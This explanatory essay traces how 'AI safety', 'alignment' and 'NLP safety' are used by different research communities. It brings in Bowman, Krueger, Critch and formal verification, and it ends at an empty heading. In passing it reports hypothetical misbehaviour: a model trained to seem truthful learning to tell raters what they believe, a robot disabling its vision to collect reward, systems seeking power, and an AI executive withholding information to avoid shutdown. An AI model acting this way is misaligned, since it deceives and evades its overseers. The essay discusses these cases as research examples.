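# What "AI safety," "alignment" and "NLP safety" mean in natural language processing research

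## What is the dispute, and how did it reach language research?

"AI safety" and "alignment" both refer to work on making artificial intelligence behave acceptably, but different groups use the terms for different problems. Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, usually use "AI safety" to mean existential safety, which is work to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Researchers in software verification mean a formal requirement that a specified bad event never happens. People who build chatbots often mean more immediate problems, such as stopping the system from abusing its users or explaining how to make a weapon. "Alignment" always involves making a system's behaviour fit some standard, but the standard varies between papers.

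These groups now work on the same systems, the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publish at the same conferences. A reader who sees "safety" in a title cannot tell whether the paper concerns insults or the end of civilisation. Some researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have therefore chosen other labels, such as "NLP safety" and "normative alignment", while others see some use in the broad ones.

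### Language models and the people who study them

NLP researchers build and study computer systems that handle human language, such as machine translation and speech recognition. The field's main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), runs its best-known conferences. The field is not large. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, counted 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in about three years.

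A language model is a system trained on text to predict and generate text. Most current models start with a stage called pre-training, which uses an enormous collection of writing. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Pre-training gives the model broad competence with language but very little guidance about what people want from it. After this stage alone, a model given a question may continue with an answer or with more questions in the same style.

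Developers supply the guidance through fine-tuning, which means training the pre-trained model further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. One form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's judgements. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the standard formulation the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to shift the language model towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

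This procedure does not specify what the raters should prefer. A team can ask them to reward politeness, accuracy, or a refusal to help with a crime without changing the mathematics. People with quite different worries can therefore use the same method and give their work the same name.

That makes the names overloaded, because different groups use each one with a different established meaning. A verification researcher and an existential safety researcher may each have an exact definition of safety in mind and still be talking about different things. This differs from vagueness, where a word has one meaning with unclear boundaries. Two people who disagree about who is "tall" can settle on a number of centimetres, but no threshold can reconcile separate meanings. Some of the meanings are also vague. For example, it is unclear how bad a catastrophe must be to compare with extinction.

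### Bowman's case to his own field

By 2021, people working on long-term risks from AI were turning to language models but had little contact with the field that had studied such models all along. Samuel Bowman, an NLP researcher at New York University, pointed this out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). The paper mainly argued that his colleagues, reacting to industry hype, were describing language systems as weaker than they were.

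Much of Bowman's evidence came from citations. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that a simple program could fool many of the best systems of the time, but not people, by adding a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading-comprehension test. The strongest of those systems scored 39 out of 100 on one of their altered test sets; a model from 2019 scored 69. Papers kept citing the 2017 result as though it described current systems. Bowman also randomly selected ten papers on pre-trained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT, a Google model from 2018.

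He thought the habit was already doing harm. Suppose a company runs a biased system that works well for the company. If researchers insist that the system does not understand language, the company, which can see that the system is useful, has little reason to believe them when they add, correctly, that it is hurting people.

Bowman argued that the habit also left the field badly placed to prepare for stronger systems. He reported that many philosophers, economists and machine learning researchers considered highly capable AI dangerous by default, and that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had already put more than $200 million into research on such risks. The jump in abilities from OpenAI's GPT-2 to its successor GPT-3 had drawn these researchers towards language models, yet "there has been little interaction" between them and NLP. Bowman knew people in both communities, but he gave no count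 of shared authors or citations to support this claim.

For readers who had not met the arguments, he set out four hypotheses:

- The organisations that first build highly capable AI may become too powerful for anyone to hold to account.
- A system may have the wrong objective, or may have learned the right one imperfectly, and the flaw may show only in unfamiliar situations.
- Almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to gather money, computing power or influence as a means to it.
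- Neural networks are hard to inspect, so these problems may be difficult to spot, while the usefulness of the systems tempts people to deploy them anyway.

Bowman argued that NLP should engage with these worries whether or not they are sound. If they are, he wrote, the field should move effort away from making models bigger and towards interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), control and evaluation, and should press for oversight of large-scale research. If they rest on misunderstandings, clearing those up would be valuable because it could redirect the money and make public alarm less likely to hold back useful technology.

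The argument works only if engagement by NLP researchers could help settle the question, and Bowman's own assessment leaves that uncertain. He wrote that none of the four arguments was conclusive, though all had "resisted straightforward attempts at falsification". Believers can read that as a sign of strength, and sceptics as a sign that nobody yet knew how to test the arguments.

His practical requests were more modest, and a researcher could agree to all of them without being persuaded about extinction. He asked anyone who reports a model's failure to make clear what kind of model it was, whether it was significantly less capable than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. He also wanted better benchmarks, analysis tools that carry over easily to new models, and better forecasts of what larger models will do.

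Bowman's paper appeared at the ACL's annual meeting in Dublin in May 2022. At the same meeting, a team that included him handed out flyers for a survey of the field, and the answers suggest that his audience was less dismissive than the lack of contact implied. Michael and colleagues found that 58% of respondents thought understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. A substantial minority found it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

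These figures need to be read with care. The 327 respondents made up about 5% of the people eligible, and the team recruited partly through Twitter and its own contacts. Americans were heavily over-represented, and researchers in China, India and Japan were under-represented. The AGI question also combined benefits and risks, so someone who expected mostly benefits could agree without sharing any of Bowman's concern.

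### A research group at NYU, and the objections

Bowman then founded the NYU Alignment Research Group, with about a dozen researchers committed from the start. He explained the group to his colleagues in a post on NYU's website, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*. In the post, "AI safety" mostly means existential safety, though he also covers mass surveillance and political persuasion.

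Progress in the field was quick, and much of it was accidental. Nobody had designed GPT-3 to pick up a task from a few examples or to work through problems step by step, but it turned out to be a good basis for both. Bowman thought another decade at that rate could plausibly bring human-like behaviour in most aspects of language use, reasoning and planning. Such systems could give a government the equivalent of one censor for every citizen, and people would be tempted to set them to work on long-range goals with little supervision. The only firm requirements for the risks he described were that systems become competent enough and remain too opaque for people to audit.

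In one of Bowman's examples, developers use RLHF to make a model truthful, and its answers seem to improve. For the models of the time, he expected the training to instil something like "try to tell the truth". A model with a detailed enough picture of its own situation might instead learn to give answers that its developers believe, true or not. Raters could not easily tell the two apart, since both kinds of answer would please them. Bowman admitted that the problem is hard to study in advance, because he did not see that degree of awareness in the models then available.

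He expected colleagues to ask whether this was effective altruism under another name, and answered "a little, but not really". He had come across some of the ideas through that community, but he did not think they belonged to it in particular. The financial connection was closer, since some of the group's money came from Open Philanthropy, which is close to effective altruism. He encouraged others in NLP to apply there too.

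He offered technical researchers a set of open problems that looked like NLP. One was to find out when a model fine-tuned to be truthful on simple questions stays truthful on harder ones. Another was to find out how far a model's written reasoning can diverge from its actual behaviour. A third was to have people solve a task reliably with the help of an unreliable model that has knowledge they lack.

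Some of the resistance came from people friendly to Bowman. Chris Potts, a Stanford linguist who had co-supervised his doctorate, interviewed him in February 2023 and called the paper's stance controversial. Potts (2023), in *Podcast episode*, agreed that researchers should report accurately what systems can do, but said he was also tempted to understate it. Strangers write to him with plans such as screening job applicants with a model trained on film reviews, and he wants to tell them that it cannot work. He reasoned that this may undersell the technology, since something would probably work, but could prevent real harm. Bowman replied that he had been writing about how researchers talk to one another, and that careful evidence would be enough to discredit the job-screening plan without exaggeration.

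Potts had more trouble with the group's name and asked what on earth alignment was. Bowman used BERT as an example. He said that pre-training is work on capabilities, because it teaches the model English and some facts about the world, while the fine-tuning that tells it which task to do is more or less alignment. Potts objected that this was "a weird and confusing branding for something we all do". He added that the word doesn't specify whom the system should be aligned with, whether people alive now or future people, the wealthy or the poor. Bowman replied that researchers often leave that question to AI governance and treat steering a system as a separate technical problem, though he did not wholly accept this division himself. Potts did not dispute that getting systems to do what people intend is important, but he thought the word carried commitments that its technical definition did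 not mention.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, raised a broader objection in her presidential address to the association, *ACL Is Not an AI Conference* (Bender, 2024). Bowman's paper discusses her work on meaning, mostly because he thought others cited it for more than it showed, but her address was not a reply to him. She granted that machine learning provides many useful techniques for language technology, but she was concerned about the shift of focus to "AI". She listed the field's own questions, including how languages differ and how they represent information. On that view, "AI safety" would be an awkward name for a branch of NLP, whatever the work consisted of.

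By 2026, the separation that Bowman described had narrowed a good deal, but the conferences had not agreed on a name for the shared area. EMNLP, one of the field's largest conferences, listed "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" (large language models) first among the topics in its 2025 *Call for Main Conference Papers*. ACL's 2026 *Main Conference* page lists the same topic, separately from "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness". But EMNLP's 2026 *Call for Main Conference Papers* lists "LLM Security" and has no heading for safety or alignment. The only related topic at EACL, the European conference, is "Ethics and NLP". Neither "safety" nor "alignment" appears among the standing areas that ACL Rolling Review, the conferences' shared reviewing service, uses to match papers with reviewers.

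## What do effective altruists and verification researchers mean by "AI safety"?

When Bowman wrote about "AI safety" for his NLP colleagues, he mostly meant existential safety. That usage developed among effective altruists and people close to them. Many effective altruists care about the welfare of future people, and extinction would prevent all of those lives as well as end the present ones.

Researchers in software verification, who prove mathematically that programs meet their requirements, have used "safety" since the 1970s to mean that a program never does some specified thing, regardless of how bad that thing would be. For example, "the program never prints a blank page" is a safety requirement.

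### How the phrase widened

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who worries about human extinction himself, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people with this worry adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He views this as an attempt to gain legitimacy by grouping extinction with ordinary engineering problems, such as "making self-driving cars not crash".

The attempt partly succeeded, but "AI safety" became less specific. Krueger was one of the first two research directors at the UK government's AI Safety Institute. The other, Yarin Gal, accepted the label "AI safety" for his own work but did not call it existential safety. Krueger writes that people had popularised the term "existential safety" to fight this dilution, which had seemed strategically useful a few years earlier.

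Others separated "short-term" from "long-term" safety. In January 2016, for example, *Sutskever on Talking Machines* (Muehlhauser, 2016) used "long-term AI safety" for remarks by OpenAI's research director about human-level AI that might be decades away. Krueger thought these terms implied that existential risk was far off. They also grouped research on fairness and accountability with research on self-driving cars, although the two fields were almost unrelated.

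The paper Krueger cites as an example of the widening is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five co-authors. It is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. Most of its examples involve a robot that cleans offices:

- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- It earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
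- It has to decide what to throw away, but people have time to check only a few of its decisions.
- It learns by trial and error, and one of the things it might try is putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It learns its habits in an office and then goes to work on a factory floor, where some of them are dangerous.

People can want these problems solved without believing that AI could cause extinction, so the paper supports Krueger's description of the change, but it does not confirm the motive. Amodei and his co-authors wrote that they left extreme scenarios aside because people can discuss accidents productively without them, and because talk of superintelligent systems tends to become speculative and imprecise. They may also have wanted a wider audience, but they don't say so in the paper.

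Other researchers' testimony is better evidence of this motive. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that computer scientists had been trained to describe only the benefits of their work, especially in grant applications, and that before 2018 it was hard to raise bad outcomes of any kind. That year, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery proposed that peer reviewers require authors to discuss negative impacts. By 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required such statements. Anyone who wanted to discuss extinction before these changes had a good reason to choose a milder phrase.

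Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with three colleagues for an academic audience. He later explained in a post for effective altruists that many such readers would have been unwilling to hear the whole case about extinction. The post presented many of the same research areas as ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Hendrycks and his colleagues therefore kept their main concern in the background of at least one influential paper. But that paper came out five years after *Concrete Problems*, so it doesn't establish what Amodei's group had in mind.

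Critch gives a slightly different history from Krueger, who describes a change in what counted as AI safety. In Critch's account, people still meant extinction but used "AI safety" as a euphemism for it. Other people took the words in their ordinary sense, which led to remarks such as "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety", which Critch had heard many times. He asked what AI safety could be if stopping AI-driven cars from crashing did not count. Both say the phrase caught on around 2015, but they had written a report together, so their accounts are not independent.

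### Critch's definitions

That report was *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES). Critch's employer, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), announced it in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety”* (2020). The report relates 29 research directions to existential risk and discusses AI less capable than a superintelligence but still powerful enough to threaten human existence.

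ARCHES treats existential safety as more than ordinary safety on a larger scale. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) explains the ARCHES position that the AI systems in use in 2020 posed no existential risk, but that some of their safety problems were still worth solving for the sake of existential safety because the solutions might carry over. ARCHES also holds that other present-day problems, which nobody would call safety problems, could become relevant later.

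In November of that year, Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, defined the neighbouring terms one by one:

- AI existential safety means preventing AI technology from posing risks to humanity that are at least as morally significant as extinction.
- AI safety means getting AI systems to avoid risks in general, for self-driving cars as well as for superintelligent systems.
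- AI ethics refers to the principles that developers and systems should follow, and AI governance to the work of identifying and enforcing norms for them.
- AI alignment usually means getting a system to do what a person or an institution wants. A system that tries to do so has intent alignment, and one that succeeds has impact alignment.

A former colleague of his recommended the list in *Andrew Critch on AI Existential Safety* (2021), saying that many of the field's terms are "overloaded" or have shifted over time.

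On these definitions, existential safety is an extreme special case of AI safety. Critch accepted this but warned against using the two terms as synonyms, even to hold a coalition together. Yet even Critch, who was trying hard to separate the terms, did not always draw the boundary in the same place. In the interview two months earlier, he said that "safety" usually means preventing acute harms, which happen at a particular place and time, as a car crash does. He added that humanity could also come to ruin over many years through the combined effects of many companies and systems, and that people often call the work of preventing that sort of harm "ethics". On this account, existential safety has something in common with both safety and ethics.

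He also distinguished existential safety from alignment, and said that about half his reason for writing was that he worried progress on alignment would not be enough to secure existential safety. Alignment research usually deals with one person and one system. But if thousands of organisations each have a system that does what its owner wants, the systems may still damage the world collectively, much as competing firms can overfish a sea even though none of them wants to empty it.

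Critch scored research areas out of 10 for their helpfulness to existential safety, though he called the scores entirely subjective. Robustness to unfamiliar conditions, the factory-floor problem from *Concrete Problems*, got 1. Fairness in machine learning, which many people would class as ethics, got 6. Interpretability and accountability got 8. By these scores, a funder who wanted to support existential safety and relied on the label "AI safety" could end up paying for some of the least useful work.

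### The narrow sense today

The effort to replace "AI safety" with a more exact term did not end the old usage. Krueger writes that people again use the phrase as shorthand for existential safety, while documents such as the government-commissioned *International AI Safety Report* use it for a much wider set of concerns. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts, uses the phrase for a community with shared views about catastrophe, and lists an earlier survey about existential risk as similar work.

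Early safety work on language models dealt largely with racial and gender bias. Krueger says this made it easier for the Trump administration and technology interests to treat "AI safety" as a left-wing cause, and so to dismiss worries about unemployment, weapons and extinction along with it. Some organisations then changed "safety" to "security". Still, he does not think confusion over the phrase has damaged the debate much, and he expected to have more complaints about "alignment".

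### Safety as something a program provably never does

The verification meaning comes from a difficulty with testing. A program whose parts run at the same time can pass a million tests and then fail because two parts happened to act in an unusual order. Verification researchers therefore try to prove that no order can cause a failure.

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport divided the requirements for such programs into safety properties, which require that a specified bad thing never happens, and liveness properties, which require that a specified good thing eventually happens. For a set of traffic lights, "the two crossing roads never have green at the same time" is a safety property, and "every waiting car eventually gets a green light" is a liveness property.

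Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formally defined this idea in 1985. They treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a point n at which the violation can no longer be undone, meaning that no run beginning with s₀, …, sₙ belongs to P. In the traffic light example, the violation happens at the moment both roads turn green, and a finite recording that includes that moment is enough to prove it.

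No finite recording can show that a liveness property has been violated. If a car has waited an hour, its light may still change in the next minute. Formally, any finite beginning of a run can continue in a way that satisfies the property. Engineers who want something they can check often add a deadline. "Every waiting car gets a green light within two minutes" is a safety property, because a recording of a car waiting at a red light for two minutes shows a violation.

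Traffic lights that stay red in all directions satisfy the safety property. A chatbot that never answers also satisfies its safety property if the only requirement is that it must not reveal a password. Useful systems need both safety and liveness requirements, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be expressed as a safety property combined with a liveness property.

"AI never causes human extinction" also has the form of a safety property, because if extinction happened, it would have happened by some particular time and nothing afterwards could undo it. In principle, then, the verification definition covers the effective altruists' main concern. In practice, a verification researcher needs a mathematical description of the system and of the bad event before starting work, and nobody has one for extinction.

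### A proof about a classifier

Machine learning systems became a subject for verification largely because of adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the system gives a different answer. The usual requirement for a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories, is called local robustness. If f is the classifier, x an input made up of numbers, and ε the largest change to consider, the condition is

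f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which each number is within ε of the corresponding number in x.

The bad event is a change of label, and a single altered input is enough to show that it can happen.

Take a classifier with two input numbers, a and b. It computes the score 2a − b + 0.5 and gives the label "positive" if the score is above zero. At a = b = 1 the score is 1.5, so the label is positive. Now let each number vary by up to 0.1. The score falls when a falls and when b rises, so the worst case is a = 0.9 and b = 1.1:

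2 × 0.9 − 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.2.

The lowest possible score is above zero, so the label cannot change. This one calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do. Changing each number by up to ε lowers the score by at most 3ε, so the guarantee holds as long as ε is below 0.5.

The guarantee does not establish that "positive" is the right label. If the classifier mislabels the original input, the proof shows that it also mislabels all the nearby ones.

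Finding the worst case is much harder in real networks, which pass numbers through many layers. A fast method is to compute a range for each intermediate number and pass the ranges forward. These ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. For example, if one unit computes a + b, another computes a − b, and the output is their sum, then with the same inputs as before, the units range from 1.8 to 2.2 and from −0.2 to 0.2. The method therefore gives an output between 1.6 and 2.4. But the sum is 2a, which stays between 1.8 and 2.2. The method's range is too wide because it treats the units as independent, although both depend on the same a. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the method fails to prove a true guarantee. Exact methods avoid this by considering which units are switched on or off, but the number of combinations can double with every unit.

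Language adds another difficulty because words can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.1. Researchers can instead list permitted changes, such as replacing each word with one of a few synonyms. If every word in a 20-word review has four permitted substitutes, there are 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion, and a proof has to cover all of them. Such a proof still doesn't cover rewrites of the whole sentence.

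Effective altruists also hear work of this kind described as safety. Chongli Qin, a DeepMind researcher who helped develop methods for making neural networks more robust, gave a talk on safety and consistency in machine learning that effective altruists published on their website. From its title, a listener could have expected a talk about extinction or one about small changes to inputs.

### Why "never say anything harmful" resists such a proof

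People who build chatbots usually worry about harmful output. "The chatbot never says anything harmful" looks like a safety property, because a harmful answer appears at a definite moment and nobody can take it back. But a proof needs a rule for deciding which texts are harmful, and the words alone often do not determine this. For example, the maximum safe dose of a painkiller is useful to a nurse and possibly dangerous to someone in despair. Several answers may also each be harmless but together amount to instructions for a crime.

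A team can prove something simpler than the absence of harm, such as that a system never prints any of a hundred forbidden phrases. This is easy to prove because a filter can delete them. But the filter will miss a threat worded differently and may delete a quotation from a page that helps victims of threats, so the team hasn't proved what its users wanted to know.

It is also hard to guarantee that a language model will never produce a given text, because at each step the model normally assigns every possible next word a probability above zero. If the system chooses words at random according to those probabilities, any text can appear, including very harmful text, though the chance may be extremely small. Developers can exclude the least likely words, but for most systems a realistic claim would be about how often an output occurs.

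Very low failure rates are hard to establish by testing, and Critch calculates how low they may need to be. In the example, AI systems perform an operation a million times, and any one of those operations could cause a catastrophe. For a 55% chance that all of them are safe, each must be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%, since 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a tester would need about five million independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident of that figure, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the tests.

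*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) tries to bring the standards of verification to the most capable AI systems. Its contributors came from universities including Berkeley, MIT and Stanford, and from research groups such as FAR AI. They point out that society already demands strong evidence of safety for critical infrastructure, and argue that AI may soon be at least as safety-critical. They want developers to be required to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety if it exceeds some threshold of risk or capability.

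The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a probability, and the proposal does not require proving a theorem about every sentence a model might produce. For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how doses change blood sugar, and the specification might limit the chance of a dangerously low level to one in a million.

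Yoshua Bengio, one of the contributors, and other colleagues addressed uncertainty about the world model in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their method searches the theories of how the world works that fit the evidence for a cautious one, which predicts a high chance of harm from a proposed action. If that chance is above a limit, a guardrail rejects the action. The paper bounds the true probability of harm under certain assumptions, but leaves open how to build a practical guardrail.

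These replies are persuasive for systems that do a limited job in a well-understood setting. For a general chatbot, the world model would have to predict what millions of readers will do with the answers, and the specification would have to define harm, which was the original problem. Cautious theories help when the consequences of an answer are uncertain, but not when people agree about the consequences and disagree about whether the answer was harmful.

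### What machine learning researchers understood in 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, asked researchers outside these debates about both terms in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 76% of the 97 participants had heard of AI safety in some capacity and 41% had heard of AI alignment, so at least a third had heard of "safety" but not "alignment".

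Gates selected 92 of the 97 participants at random from submissions to the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML in 2021. The other five came through recommendations. Of the 97, 38 were PhD students and 57 worked in the United States. Only about a dozen worked on NLP, too few to give a reliable figure for that field.

People can also say they have heard of AI safety without meaning what effective altruists mean by it. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), one of the anonymous transcripts, Gates asks the question half an hour into the conversation, a few minutes after describing an AI chief executive that withholds information so that nobody will shut it down. The participant, a computational neuroscientist, has heard of AI safety and describes it as closely related to AI ethics, with algorithms or protocols to ensure that a system does what it is supposed to do and "behaves safely in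 a variety of circumstances". This explanation does not mention extinction and is closer to Critch's general definition than to the effective altruists' usage.

The participant asked whether this was correct. Gates replied that there was no one definition and that the field seemed sprawling. Gates then asked about alignment, which the participant had not heard of, and described it as "more long-term focused AI safety", offering two definitions and adding that there were many others.

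David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, used the narrow sense unprompted. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), he says his worries are "pretty mainstream among AI safety people" and describes machines that make themselves more powerful in a runaway process. He then wonders why those people do not talk more about runaway governments. He uses "AI safety people" to mean a specific community that fears runaway AI. He had spent time with that community and described himself as a hanger-on, which probably explains why he used the narrow sense without being asked about it.

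Two transcripts are too few to show how common either understanding was, but the analysis of the full set shows signs of the same confusion. Gates asked some participants whether they worked, or would work, on long-term safety. Some said yes because they already did another kind of safety research, and this answer was common enough that the analysts created a separate category for it. Gates also reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that some participants took alignment research to mean ethics. Participants' answers about whether the field interests them are hard to interpret if they had a different field in mind.

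The figures have other weaknesses. Gates converted the answers about both terms into yes or no by hand. One person did most of the other coding, and nobody checked all of it. Participants may also have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Gates explains in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that the first 11 people whose transcripts were published had answered a cold email and were paid. Five of the 11 were included because their opinions on safety seemed especially useful, and they had thought about alignment far more than most.

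The percentages are also old. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) warns that even survey results from a few years ago may no longer hold, because ChatGPT changed how people saw progress towards human-level AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT about eight months after Gates's interviews ended, and the share of researchers who have heard of AI safety and alignment is almost certainly higher now. A new count of who has heard of the terms would not show whether researchers agree any better on what they mean.

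## What does "NLP safety" cover, and why use that label?

People who build chatbots began to talk about safety because their systems said terrible things to the public. In March 2016 Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay and soon shut it down because it produced offensive language. Systems like this learn from huge numbers of online conversations and pick up the insults in them. In NLP, "safety" came to mean mainly protection from harm done by what a system says. Online platforms already used the word in a similar way, for the "trust and safety" teams that remove abuse and pornography.

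NLP researchers also used the broader phrase "AI safety" fairly early. In 2018, Allen Schmaltz proposed that NLP papers about systems for the public include a summary for lay readers and an "AI Safety Disclosure" (in Alfano, Hovy and colleagues' *Proceedings of the Second ACL Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing*).

### Three ways for a chatbot to fail

The clearest account of the NLP meaning comes from Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*. They worked at Facebook, Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and elsewhere, and they were trying to help researchers decide whether to release "chit-chat" systems, which have no particular task and will talk about anything. They used "safety" as a summary term for some of the ethical problems of releasing such a system, and described three of them:

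- In the Instigator effect, the system produces the harmful content itself, as Tay did. The content need not be offensive to everyone. One chatbot read out a newspaper article announcing that Santa Claus was dead, which is a problem only if a child is listening.
- In the Yea-sayer effect, the user says something harmful and the system goes along with it. When a tester told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo joined in.
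- In the Impostor effect, the system gives advice in a dangerous situation where the user needs an expert. A person taking OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that they could drink until then. The researchers who ran that study gave the potential harm as death.

A filter that checks only the system's own words will miss many of these failures. For example, "I agree with you" is harmless by itself but may be vile as a reply to a racist remark. Cleaning the training data has the same limitation. In a 2018 experiment, Cercas Curry and Rieser found that a model trained on filtered conversations was less offensive but still gave flirtatious or retaliatory replies when users abused it. Dinan and colleagues concluded that cleaner data might fix the Instigator effect,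 but that avoiding the other two effects requires a system that can recognise the situation it is in.

The most successful remedy they reported was a separate classifier that checks both the user's message and the model's answer. If it flags either one, the system sends a stock reply instead. The method's developers also applied it to requests for medical advice.

How well a remedy appears to work also depends on what researchers measure. Estimates of the share of user messages that are abusive range from 5% to 30%, so several teams have tested ways for chatbots to respond to abuse. In one comparison, avoiding the subject was the best way to stop users from repeating the abuse. But Dinan and colleagues warned that a strategy can reduce repeat abuse and still fall short on safety, because a chatbot that changes the subject after a racist remark may seem to condone it.

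They called the notion of safety "ill-defined", because people disagree about which language is safe and their views change over time. The Impostor effect is a partial exception, since people in any culture would recognize a harm such as poisoning. The tests they released can reveal particular errors but, as they acknowledged, cannot prove that there are none, and they left formal methods to future work. They also rejected defining safety as the absence of risk, and preferred to ask how well users, developers and technology together can anticipate new threats and changes in values. This is a different aim from both verifying a safety property and preventing extinction.

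### A longer list of harms

Privacy leaks, environmental harm and worse performance for some groups of users were outside the scope of that work. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, December 2021) covers all three in a broader list. It sorts 21 risks into six areas and marks each as already observed or only anticipated.

| Area | Examples |
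|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes, hate speech, worse performance in some languages |
| Information hazards | Leaking private data from the training text, or correctly guessing private facts |
| Misinformation harms | Bad medical or legal advice, loss of trust in shared information |
| Malicious uses | Scams, disinformation, code for cyberattacks, censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Overreliance on a system that seems human, manipulation of users |
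| Automation, access and environmental harms | Worse jobs, unequal access, energy use |

Several of these harms do not involve offensive text. A fraudster can use a polite, fluent email to deceive someone who never interacts with the system. The harm from energy use is unrelated to the content of the answers.

Reducing one harm can also increase another. Weidinger and colleagues warned that measures against toxic speech can make a model work worse for some social groups. Dinan and colleagues reviewed research showing that common datasets for detecting offensive language link African American English with toxicity. A filter trained on these datasets may therefore block harmless messages written in African American English.

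The DeepMind list is now a standard reference for the safety of language models, but its title refers to "ethical and social risks". Although the report aims to broaden discussion of "AI safety and ethics", it leaves out risks that depend on superintelligence or on abilities several years away. For some of the long-term risks, it refers readers to the literature on "existential risk and AI Safety". It therefore deals partly with risks that the existing AI safety literature did not cover. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which combines many classifications of risks from AI in general, later used the list as its starting framework, partly because it was among the most cited.

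*Scaling Language Models* (2021), another DeepMind paper from the same month, uses both meanings. It describes the language model Gopher and gives the development of safe AI as a central motivation for the work. For example, people might supervise very advanced systems by using language to break a task into pieces small enough to check. The paper also discusses everyday harms, and recommends addressing many of them when someone builds a product, because "safety depends on the application". A moderation tool, for instance, has to recognise insults that a children's chatbot should never produce.

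### What recent NLP papers count as safety

Some NLP researchers have used "safety" to refer specifically to bodily harm. *SafeText* (2022) tested whether language models could tell safe from unsafe advice in everyday situations. The models did this poorly and sometimes produced unsafe advice, although results from models of that period are weak evidence about current ones. *Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems*, by Mei, Kabir and colleagues, used "text safety" that same year for the problem of systems whose recommendations could injure or kill someone.

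Most NLP safety work is about offensive or discriminatory content. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, EACL 2026) reviews 43 studies. Toxicity was the most common concern, and the review cites 21 papers on it. Crime, discrimination and mental health also came up often. Some studies used a single category of harm and one used 44.

Toxicity is prominent partly because of how they searched. Their query matched papers that mentioned "toxicity detection" or "bias mitigation" even if the word "safety" never appeared. They also quote a broad definition of toxicity, which includes not only racism, sexism and mockery of people's bodies but also sensitive discussion of politics and military conflicts.

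By contrast, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 300 publications from ACL conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, selected by searching abstracts for "safe" or "safety." This is a better way to find out what researchers call safety, but it misses papers on hate speech whose abstracts use neither word.

Even within NLP, "safety" can mean a whole range of harms or just one category of them. *NLP for Social Good* (Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues, 2025) groups safety with malicious uses and treats toxicity and privacy as separate harms. In the same survey, "physical safety" means using NLP to protect people from violence by others, for instance by finding patterns in police reports.

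These are still specialist concerns in NLP. *What Limits Us?* (2026) classified the limitations that NLP researchers state in their own papers. Of roughly 16,000 papers, 246 mentioned potential misuse, 228 mentioned societal and ethical risks, and 128 mentioned toxicity, each fewer than 2%. These figures probably understate researchers' interest, because many NLP papers discuss harm in a separate ethics section, and others, such as a paper on Finnish grammar, may have no such risk worth mentioning.

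### Who says "NLP safety"?

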